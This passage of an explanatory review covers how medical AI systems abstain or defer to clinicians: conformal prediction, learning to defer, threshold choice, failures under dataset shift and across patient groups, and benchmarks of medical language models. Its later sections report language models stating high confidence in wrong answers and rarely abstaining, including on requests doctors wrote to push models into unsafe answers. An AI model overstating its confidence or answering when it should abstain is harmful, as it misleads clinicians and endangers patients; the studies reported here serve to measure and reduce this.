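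The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. For a hospital that uses one sample of 99 patients, the true rate will usually be between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration patients, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set with both diagnoses as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. Whether they are right depends on the score. In the table, the same patient at 55% gets both diagnoses with one cut-off and neither with the other. To detect novelty, the score has to measure it directly, for example as the distance to the nearest past patient with the diagnosis being considered. Someone far from every past patient would then get an empty set.

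### Why a 10% target can mean 12.5% errors

The 10% error target applies to all the sets, including those that lead to a referral. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 patients and gives 800 a single diagnosis and 200 a set containing both possible diagnoses. About 100 of the 1,000 sets will miss the true diagnosis. A set that contains both diagnoses cannot miss it, so all the errors fall among the 800 patients who received a single diagnosis. Their error rate is about 100/800, or 12.5%.

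Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula for two diagnoses:

error rate among single answers = (error target − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single answers

Empty sets lower the error rate among the answers because each one counts towards the 10% of errors that a 90% guarantee allows, although the patient is referred and receives no wrong answer. If 5% of the sets were empty and 80% held one diagnosis, the error rate among the answers would be 5/80, or about 6%. If no set were empty and only 40% held one diagnosis, it would be 10/40, or 25%, so a hospital using a system labelled "90% guaranteed" could be getting one wrong answer in four.

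The formula is exact when the system learns each patient's true diagnosis before assessing the next. With a fixed calibration sample it is approximate, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers had overlooked this difference. A developer can still use the formula to estimate the error rate at each target and choose a stricter target if necessary. Some combinations of error rate and share of cases given a single answer may be impossible to achieve. On a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade, one of their predictors gave exactly one answer in at most about 40% of cases, whatever the target.

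*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a method that produces single answers more often while keeping the overall guarantee. If no sets are empty, the method reduces referrals without adding wrong answers, because total errors stay at 100 per 1,000 patients.

An average error rate over all patients can also hide the errors that matter most. If 5% of patients have cancer, the sets could leave out cancer for every one of them and still miss the true diagnosis only 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to prevent this by calibrating separately on patients with and without cancer, so that the error target applies to each group. The developer then needs enough confirmed cancer cases to calibrate on.

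### Why no method can guarantee accuracy for each patient

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients. A young patient would want a 95% chance that the range is right for someone like them.

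No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every patient and still give useful ranges without making assumptions about how outcomes vary. If a model uses age, weight and a dozen blood results, probably no past patient matches the new one exactly. Past records are then informative only if similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, which conformal prediction does not assume. Without that assumption, people with this exact combination of results might respond differently from everyone else, and no finite set of records could rule that out. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage for each combination would therefore need uselessly wide ranges. For a measurement such as blood pressure, Barber and colleagues recount a proof that the average width would be infinite.

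Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to meet it is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if the other 0.5% of patients all fell in one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup's error rate would be only 5%. Such ranges are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

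The requirement can be met if the developer specifies the groups in advance. For example, calibrating separately on children and adults gives each group its own guarantee, though it still holds only on average within the group. All these guarantees assume that future patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, and dataset shift can violate that assumption.

### Learning to defer

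The methods described so far use information only about the model or its inputs, but whether a referral helps also depends on the clinician. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Learning to defer trains the system on the clinician's past decisions as well as the true diagnoses. Madras and colleagues choose the model's predictions and the referrals together so as to minimise

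total loss = sum over patients of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × clinician's loss]

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A developer can add a penalty for each deferral. If the clinician's loss were the same for every patient, the method would reduce to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

A computer cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change to a network usually leaves every answer the same and so gives no hint of which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a smoother substitute. They treat "defer" as one more option beside the diagnoses, and the network divides a total of 1 among all the options. The loss for one patient is

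loss = −log(share given to the true diagnosis) − m × log(share given to "defer")

where m is 1 if the clinician got this patient right and 0 if not. The closer a share is to zero, the larger its penalty. When the clinician was right, training therefore raises the share for "defer" as well as the share for the true diagnosis. When the clinician was wrong, it raises only the share for the true diagnosis.

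Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the system will defer whenever the clinician is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the model gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, and clinicians correctly diagnose 97% of similar patients. After ideal training, the system would assign about 0.46 to pneumonia, 0.05 to heart failure and 0.49 to "defer". It would defer despite the model's high confidence, because this lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 3%. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would probably have let the model answer. If the model's confidence were only 60% and clinicians were right 55% of the time, the system would answer.

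The clinician may do better than the model because of information that the model lacks, such as the findings of a physical examination. The system doesn't have that information either, so it has to learn from the model's inputs which patients the information tends to help with.

### Training the model and the referral rule together

A simpler approach estimates the model's accuracy and the clinician's accuracy separately and sends each patient to the one with the higher estimate. CoDoC, a medical system, works similarly, learning from clinicians' past decisions when to rely on an existing model's score. Mozannar and Sontag show how training the model separately from the referral rule can fall short. If the clinician always diagnoses one of two patient groups correctly, a simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group well. A model trained together with the referral rule can leave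 that group to the clinician and fit the other.

An experiment compared joint and separate training on photographs of everyday objects, with a simulated expert. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. The researchers' version of the loss from Madras and colleagues failed in this experiment because the system learned never to defer.

A jointly trained model may do badly on the patients it has learned to leave to the clinician, so a hospital cannot safely switch off referrals during a staff shortage. Madras and colleagues suggest a way to train the model so that it still predicts well on its own.

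A referral rule can also widen gaps in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flagged offensive tweets, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated expert. When a rule based on separate confidence estimates divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points. A hospital would therefore need to compare error rates across patient groups under the combined system, even if it had already checked the model and the clinicians separately.

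### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Recent theoretical work addresses weaknesses in these training losses. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explains that Mozannar and Sontag's loss can miss a perfect combination of model and referral rule even when one is among the options, and develops alternatives. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates the probability of each diagnosis separately from the reliability of each expert, so that the two are not shares of the same total. Collecting experts' answers for training is another obstacle, but *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that training can succeed with substantially fewer answers.

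Many hospitals buy a finished model that they cannot retrain. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) analyses a two-stage design for this case, in which the model stays fixed and only the referral rule is trained. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested the design on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Their referral rule had three options: accept the AI's answer, send the X-ray to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist along with the AI's output.

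| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who always see the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Referral rule with two options (AI or unaided radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Referral rule with three options | 97.5% |

The three-option system deferred 38% of cases. The ordinary two-option rule did no better than the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the rule had too little data to learn from. The result suggests that clinicians benefit from seeing the AI's output in some cases and not in others.

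The system's gain seems to have come from learning which reader was best for each type of finding, so it does not show that the system recognised uncertain patients. A rule based only on which of 14 findings was in question, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture, also reached 97.5%, and adding the image did not help. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' answers into one combined reader, because different radiologists had read different images. A single radiologist on duty may have different strengths from this combined reader.

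*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and the extra information to send. Suppose a junior doctor makes 12 errors per 100 cases unaided and 4 with the patient's previous scan, and the system counts fetching the scans as equivalent to 2 errors. A senior doctor makes 8 errors with or without the scan. The best choice is the junior doctor with the scan, for a total of 6. A system that chose the doctor first and the information afterwards would pick the senior doctor, who makes fewer errors when both work unaided. The experiments did not involve patients; one used a fact-checking dataset.

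### Choosing the threshold

Most of these methods give each patient a score, and someone has to decide how low a score leads to a referral. Developers usually use a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. They sort test patients from most to least certain and work down the list, recalculating the error rate among the patients included so far. A good score puts most errors near the bottom of the list, so the curve stays low until coverage is almost complete, whereas a useless score gives a roughly flat curve at the model's overall error rate.

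Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which was about 0.01 in the brain tumour study. The area averages over every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, so a model with a smaller area can still be worse at the threshold a hospital needs.

A hospital with a firm safety standard can pick a point on the curve by capping the error rate, as in the previous section. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse, fixing the share of cases the system answers and minimising the errors among them. This suits a hospital with a firm limit on staff.

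The curve is estimated from a limited number of test patients, so a threshold that meets the target in testing may miss it in use. If a model makes 5 errors on 500 test patients, the observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 2%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a procedure for choosing a threshold strict enough to keep the true error rate below the target with a stated level of confidence.

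The curve describes only the model, so choosing the safest threshold also requires knowing the clinicians' error rates. The table below groups the 1,000 Hospital A patients from the previous section by the model's certainty.

| Patients, most certain first | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Selective risk if the model answers down to here | Team's total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 5 | 5 | 1.0% | 80 |
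| 501–650 | 9 | 15 | 2.2% | 74 |
| 651–800 | 18 | 20 | 4.0% | 72 |
| 801–850 | 12 | 9 | 5.2% | 75 |
| 851–1,000 | 56 | 31 | 10.0% | 100 |

The team makes the fewest errors when the model answers for the first 800 patients. The model makes no more errors than clinicians would in each row up to that point, but it makes more in the rows below it. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital should compare the harm in each row instead of the number of errors.

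Staffing may rule out the best threshold. Reviewing 200 referrals takes 33 hours. If clinicians have only 25 hours, they can review 150 patients, so the model has to answer for the other 850 and the team makes 75 errors instead of 72. The selective risk is then 5.2%. If the hospital's standard is 4%, it cannot meet that standard with the clinician hours available and must find more staff, use the model on fewer patients or do without it.

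A fixed uncertainty threshold treats similar patients alike, but the number of referrals varies from day to day and can overload clinicians on busy days. Referring the 20 patients with the least certain predictions each day keeps the workload steady, but a patient who would get a review on a quiet Sunday might not get one on a busy Monday.

Clinicians' accuracy can also fall as referrals accumulate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical workload was 50. Their system counts the cases it has already sent to a person and allows for expected fatigue before sending another. It can refer a hard case early in a session and answer a similar one itself later, when the person is likely to be tired. The developer sets lower and upper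 limits on the share of cases referred, and training penalises the system for going outside them. In tests on several image datasets, the system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. The people in these tests were simulated, using a formula that made their accuracy rise briefly as they warmed up and then decline.

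## Tests of uncertainty scores on unfamiliar hospitals and patient groups

Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that two models can be wrong equally often on the same scans, but only one may have low confidence scores when it is wrong. Abstention can remove errors only from that model. Researchers can test a model for this without clinicians by withholding its least certain predictions and counting the errors among the rest.

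### Tests in which abstaining removes errors

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* in which a neural network looked for four abnormalities on chest X-rays and could abstain on each one separately. The system calculated the entropy of its prediction for each abnormality and withheld the prediction if the entropy was above a threshold. A patient could therefore get an automatic answer about one abnormality while a radiologist checked for another. On a large public collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, withholding 30% of the predictions cut the balanced error (the average of the false negative and false positive rates) by 25% to 36%, or 7 to 9 percentage points. These figures imply that the balanced error was roughly a quarter before any predictions were withheld and still close to a fifth among those the system kept.

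Withholding 30% of predictions can leave radiologists with more than 30% of the X-rays to read, because they must open any image on which the system abstains at least once. If abstentions on the four abnormalities were independent, the system would answer all four questions for only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of patients, and a radiologist would have to open the other 76% of the images. The system probably abstains on several abnormalities at once when an image is hard, which would lower that share, though not below 30%.

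A rule that rarely abstains can also catch errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a medical vision-language model on 1,000 scans, of which it misclassified 34. The rule withheld only 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, which lowered the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%. The model still gave the other 22 wrong answers. Because there were so few errors, the share that the rule catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%.

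Abstention sometimes improves results mostly for healthy patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a test on images of the digestive tract after a change in resolution. When the model answered only the most certain quarter of cases, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. The false positive rate fell from 15.5% to 1.5%, but the false negative rate was still 39%, down from 54%. A hospital that read only the accuracy figure might let the model clear patients on its own, and the model would then miss about two in five of the abnormal cases it answered.

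### How a model becomes confidently wrong

A classifier is usually more confident the farther a case lies from the boundary between diagnoses, even if the case resembles nothing in the training data. Suppose a model has learned that paler lungs on an X-ray mean pneumonia, and a hospital buys a machine that makes every image paler. A healthy patient who would have scored 10% on the old machine now scores 60%, so the system abstains and refers the case to a clinician. If the new machine's images are paler still, the same patient scores 95%, and the system wrongly reports pneumonia instead of abstaining.

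Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts, though none of their data was medical. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which corrects probabilities using familiar data, worked well on mildly distorted photographs but poorly on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In another test, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits received images that were not digits, and with most methods they still classified these as digits with high confidence.

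Abstention can still work with a poorly calibrated score if the score ranks the errors as least certain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* therefore tests this ranking by comparing a model's accuracy at each level of coverage with the accuracy it would have if the rule withheld every wrong prediction before any right one. The gap widened as the shift became more severe, so the abstention rule got worse at separating easy cases from hard ones. The tests included cancer slides from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data.

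Yesil reports that the chest X-ray system still gained from abstaining when it was trained on one collection and tested on others, including MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. But an uncertainty score that works at one new hospital may fail at the next. *SpatialUQ* (2026) applied a chest X-ray model trained on the NIH collection to two other collections without retraining it. The table shows how well three uncertainty scores separated the model's failures from its successes. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

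| Test images | Spatial consistency | Monte Carlo dropout | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (familiar) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| CheXpert (unfamiliar) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| VinBigData (unfamiliar) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The spatial score measures how inconsistent the model's outputs are across an image. On VinBigData the failures were uniform across the image, so there was little inconsistency to measure. A developer who had tested only on the first two collections would have chosen the spatial score over dropout, but dropout would have worked better at a hospital whose images resembled the third. The fused score was always close to the best, which is a reason to combine methods when the kind of shift is unknown.

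In other cases the system reacts to the shift by referring nearly every patient. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built an ensemble of five networks that suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist if the networks disagree or the probability of cancer is intermediate. They then froze every threshold and applied the system to a second public dataset.

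| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images left to radiologists | 31% | 84% |
| Average gap between stated and observed probability | 1.4 points | 19 points |
| Chance that a malignant image scores above a benign one | 94% | 79% |

On the original dataset, the system suggested no biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 malignant images. It abstained more often on the second dataset, which probably prevented many errors, but a hospital that had planned for radiologists to read a third of its images would have needed them to read five-sixths. Some of the difference may have come from how the datasets were prepared, since one marked nodules with boxes and the other with exact outlines.

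### Conformal guarantees at a different hospital

Conformal prediction returns sets of diagnoses that are guaranteed to meet their target only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides from three Dutch clinics and calibrated the sets on 1,000 image patches. The sets met their target on new patches from the same clinics but missed it on patches from two other clinics. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) had reported that sets also missed their target on mammograms from an outside hospital, even though the sets there were larger.

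The guarantee can fail even if the images look the same. Mehrtens and colleagues resampled their original slides to change the proportion with tumours, and the sets missed their target again. A separate test on seven skin conditions suggests why. The sets contained the true diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often than promised for melanoma, and the two balanced out in the average. If the sets contained the true diagnosis for 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas, they would meet a 90% target in a clinic where 20% of these patients have melanoma, but the average would fall to 82.5% in a specialist clinic where half of them do.

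### A shift found in live use

Most of these tests use archived images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also reports a live test of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS screening sites in London, on 9,266 cases from late 2023 and early 2024. The system's results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had used older data, mostly from around 2016, to set the score above which the system would recall a woman for further tests.

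After about two weeks, the system was recalling far more women than expected, 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader was recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human reader recalled 4.7% at both. They had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the human reader, and the new threshold just met that goal at the first service but missed it at the second.

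Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the older mammograms, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older scanner by the same manufacturer. Human readers had also come to recall fewer healthy women over the eight years.

This threshold was used to decide whom to recall, not when to abstain. But a decision-referral system has two cut-offs on the same kind of score. If scores rose generally, some normal scans that the system used to clear would go to radiologists, and some uncertain scans would lead to automatic recall instead of review by a radiologist.

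The London shift was fairly benign, because the system still ranked women with cancer above women without it about as well as before. When only the level of the scores has changed, a new threshold can correct most of the problem. In the thyroid test, the ranking got worse, and no threshold can restore it.

### When abstention helps some patients and not others

Patients can be unfamiliar to a model even at the hospital where it was trained, if they belong to groups that are rare in its training data or differ from the majority. In a hypothetical example, a model assesses 1,000 patients, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and an abstention rule withholds a fifth of the predictions in each group.

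| | Errors if the model answers everyone | Errors on withheld predictions | Errors on the rest | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 patients) | 90 (10%) | 54 of 180 | 36 of 720 | 5% |
| Group B (100 patients) | 30 (30%) | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 60 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |

Withholding uncertain predictions lowers the overall error rate from 12% to 7.5%, but all of the improvement is in group A. For group B, the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so the predictions it withholds are no less accurate than the ones it keeps. As a result, group B's error rate goes from three times group A's to six times.

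*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data. One of its five datasets was a set of chest X-rays, on which the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect tubes and similar devices instead. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no device, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated. As the model abstained more, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in this group rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others.

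The other datasets were not medical. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily as the model abstained more.

Jones and colleagues explain the difference by giving each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins near zero, so accuracy on the rest depends on which tail of the distribution is heavier. For example, if the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right about 69% of the time, and abstaining whenever its confidence is below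 1 raises this to 82%. In a second group with the same spread but a mean of −0.25, the model is right 40% of the time, and the same threshold lowers this to 32% because the tail of wrong predictions is heavier. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstaining always raises accuracy in a group if the model starts out right at least half the time, and always lowers it otherwise.

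A hospital may unknowingly use a model that is wrong about most patients in some group. Even when the model is right about more than half the patients in a group, that group can fall further behind others once the model starts abstaining. Jones and colleagues compared the actual abstention rule with one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, without regard to group. The worst group did better under the random choice.

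### Rare conditions

Patients with an uncommon disease are also a group, but nobody can identify them in advance. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records, their chest X-rays or both. They measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient with a condition than to a patient without it. The main model did so 73.9% of the time when it answered for everyone, and 70.5% on average across different levels of abstention. The other four standard models also got worse with abstention.

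That result can occur even when abstaining lowers the error rate. If a condition is rare, the highest risk that a model gives anyone may be around 50%. A rule based on entropy withholds those predictions first, and they belong to the patients most likely to be ill. The remaining patients have low predicted risk and are hard to rank against each other, so the ranking measure can fall. The hospital loses the model's most useful alerts unless a clinician promptly reviews the withheld cases.

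Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration. The main model's average calibration error was about 2 percentage points overall, but 49 points among patients who had the condition being predicted. The second figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error among patients who have a disease. If 6% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a risk of 6%, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet its estimate is 94 points too low for the patients who have the disease. The errors for one category of upper respiratory disease were similar, at 0.7 points overall and 92 among patients who had it. The model had probably learned how common the disease was but little about which patients had it.

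The harm to patients is the same whatever the cause. Someone with the disease gets a predicted risk of 6%, which counts as a confident "no" under an entropy rule, so the system does not abstain and nobody checks the prediction. Abstaining also tended to work worst for the conditions with the largest errors of this kind, in all three model designs. The study used data from one source and did not test a new hospital, where the problem might be worse.

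### What the remedies cost

Local recalibration means resetting a model's probabilities or thresholds with data from the hospital that will use it. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the conformal guarantee at the unfamiliar clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics. Someone has to label such images at every new site, and probably again when the equipment changes. In screening, the true outcomes may also take years to emerge, because some cancers appear only between screening rounds. Kelly and colleagues had to use the recall rate as a substitute after two weeks. This is risky if the patients have changed, because the recall rate should rise when more women have cancer. Cancer was more common in the second part of their live test than in the first.

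Hospitals can also set a separate threshold for each group, but this works only if the uncertainty score tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones within the group. In the invented example, a stricter threshold for group B would refer more of its patients but leave the error rate among the rest at 30%. The only safe choice is to refer all 100 patients in the group. At ten minutes each, the 80 additional reviews would take clinicians about 13 hours, and group B would get no benefit from the model's speed.

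Separate calibration also multiplies the data required. A skin clinic that wanted a guarantee for every combination of seven conditions, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone would need 42 calibration sets, some of them for kinds of patients it sees once a year. Mehrtens and colleagues note that anyone with that much data might do better to use it to train an improved model.

Better training addresses the cause more directly. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to minimise the error in whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. The groups' accuracies became much more similar, and abstaining then helped the worst group on every dataset, although a small gap remained on the chest X-rays. The method requires a group label for each training patient. For the chest X-rays, the label records whether the patient had a tube or other device, and many hospitals would have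 to create it by hand. For rare conditions, Lechuga López and colleagues gave patients who had them more weight in training. Calibration improved for those patients but got worse overall, and for most conditions the effect on abstention was too small to be statistically reliable.

Monitoring the abstention rate is the easiest precaution because staff do not need to know the correct diagnoses. If the thyroid system moved to a hospital with images like those in the second dataset, it would send about 42 of the first 50 images to radiologists instead of the expected 16, and staff could suspend the system on the first day. But they could not detect a problem from the rate if the new images made the model confidently wrong. To find those errors, a hospital has to check a sample of the cases the model answered, including those it called normal.

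Checking every patient group this way takes a very large sample. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison between AI and human readers needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms. Their archive of 115,973 women included 1,132 of mixed ethnicity, 21 of whom had cancer. If women of mixed ethnicity made up the same share of a screening programme, it would need more than a million mammograms to test whether the system was as accurate as a human reader for this group.

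## Tests of whether medical language models abstain when they should

Most of the models described above give each possible diagnosis a score, and a simple rule can withhold the answer when the score is too low. A large language model writes text instead. For a patient with a cough, it can name a diagnosis, decline to name one, or ask how long the cough has lasted. To make it abstain, a developer must either get a reliable confidence score from it or rely on it to decline in words. This also matters for other clinical software, since one sepsis alert passes its uncertain cases to a language model.

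### Confidence scores from a model that writes text

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes. As Tang and Chen explain, the probability of the text is different from the probability that the diagnosis in it is right. A model may assign nearly all its probability to a heart attack but look unsure because that probability is split between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing.

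Tang and Chen adapted one medical model in two ways. The first version wrote its answer as text, and the second assigned probabilities summing to 1 across a list of possible answers. The two predicted about equally well, but on three of four kinds of task, the gap between probability and observed accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller for the second version. That version also had an extra trained component and learned from more labels per image, so the output format may not explain the whole improvement.

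Asking a model for its confidence often works badly too. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain scans, cites audits in which models' stated confidence in their wrong answers averaged 82% to 97%. A hospital that deferred every case with a stated confidence below 80% would probably let most of those errors through. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many models gave wrong findings with full confidence on RadLE 2.0, a radiology test. Maximin Lange, a researcher interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive, saw models give the same confidence score to patients from unfamiliar settings as to textbook cases.

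*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A single correction is therefore unlikely to make the scores reliable in every setting, and a threshold that works for cardiology may fail for paediatrics.

### Exam questions with an option to abstain

Because confidence scores are unreliable, many researchers test whether models will say in words that they won't answer. They usually start from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. According to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), the best models score above 96%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Every standard question includes a correct answer among its options, so a model can get full marks without abstaining.

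Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made four versions of each of about 2,000 questions, half from MedQA and half from AMBOSS, a private collection:

1. the original question
2. the question with an added option to abstain
3. the question without the fact that mattered most for the answer
4. the question with both changes

They also applied conformal prediction to the models' token probabilities, with a 90% target, and treated a larger set of possible answers as a sign of greater uncertainty.

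Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the key fact did. Larger models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones, and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 82% of the original AMBOSS questions right, but only 65% when the key fact was missing and it could abstain. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both never abstained on any AMBOSS question.

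Some of these results need a cautious reading because adding an option can enlarge the set of answers even if the model is no less sure. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the average set on AMBOSS grew from 5.71 answers to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added. The researchers also told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, which does little to encourage abstention.

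The missing fact was not always essential. Human reviewers judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of the 49 shortened questions they examined. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family abstained on five of those 38, missing about seven in eight of the cases that called for abstention. They abstained on only two of the other 11.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) designed a harsher test, MedQAbstain. They deleted the correct answer, added the option "I abstain", and described the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answers, so the models could not have worked out the diagnosis.

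The wording of the option also affects how often models choose it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models, the newest being GPT-5.2. One of their three question sets came from difficult real cases published in a medical journal. When they replaced the right diagnosis with "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. The rest of the time it picked a wrong diagnosis.

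Guo and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to admitting uncertainty. A more charitable explanation for part of the gap is that when a model has identified lupus and the list omits it, "None of the above" is a more accurate answer than "I don't know". But that would not justify choosing a wrong diagnosis.

They also found that just including "I don't know" among the options made models choose wrong answers more often. Machcha and colleagues had concluded that offering an option to abstain makes models safer, mainly because the models produced larger prediction sets and abstained more often. Wrong answers are more directly related to patient harm than either of those measures, so the disagreement is a reason to test the exact wording of an abstention option before using it.

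Guo and colleagues report that larger models show a wider gap between how well they choose the right answer when it is present and how well they abstain when it is absent. This gap can grow even if larger models don't abstain less. A tiny model that guesses at random does badly at both tasks, so its gap is small. As a model's medical knowledge improves, the gap widens unless abstention improves equally fast.

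Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five newer models and told them to abstain if no option was appropriate. They removed the right answer from half of 500 MedQA questions and from half of a second set of 490. The models still picked an answer on 53% to 82% of the questions with no right answer. A "safety prompt" with instructions to abstain when uncertain, ask when context was missing and escalate urgent cases lowered the average from about 70% to 48%.

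### What exam questions leave out

Removing the correct diagnosis from four options shows whether a model will reject a bad list, but patients do not arrive with such a list, and noticing that nobody has taken a patient's temperature is a different skill. Test designers also choose how often abstention is correct. Half of the questions that Handler and colleagues asked had no correct option, and nobody knows the equivalent share in a clinic, so a 64% failure rate on such questions cannot be used to estimate how many patients would be harmed.

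A multiple-choice question also ends when the model abstains, so the score cannot show whether the abstention did any good.

To better reflect clinical practice, Handler and colleagues also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of conversations with patients and clinicians that includes doctors' criteria for a good reply. They added 191 requests that doctors wrote to push models into unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, first with the usual prompt and then with the safety prompt.

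| Model | MedQA questions with no right option | HealthBench conversations | Requests designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

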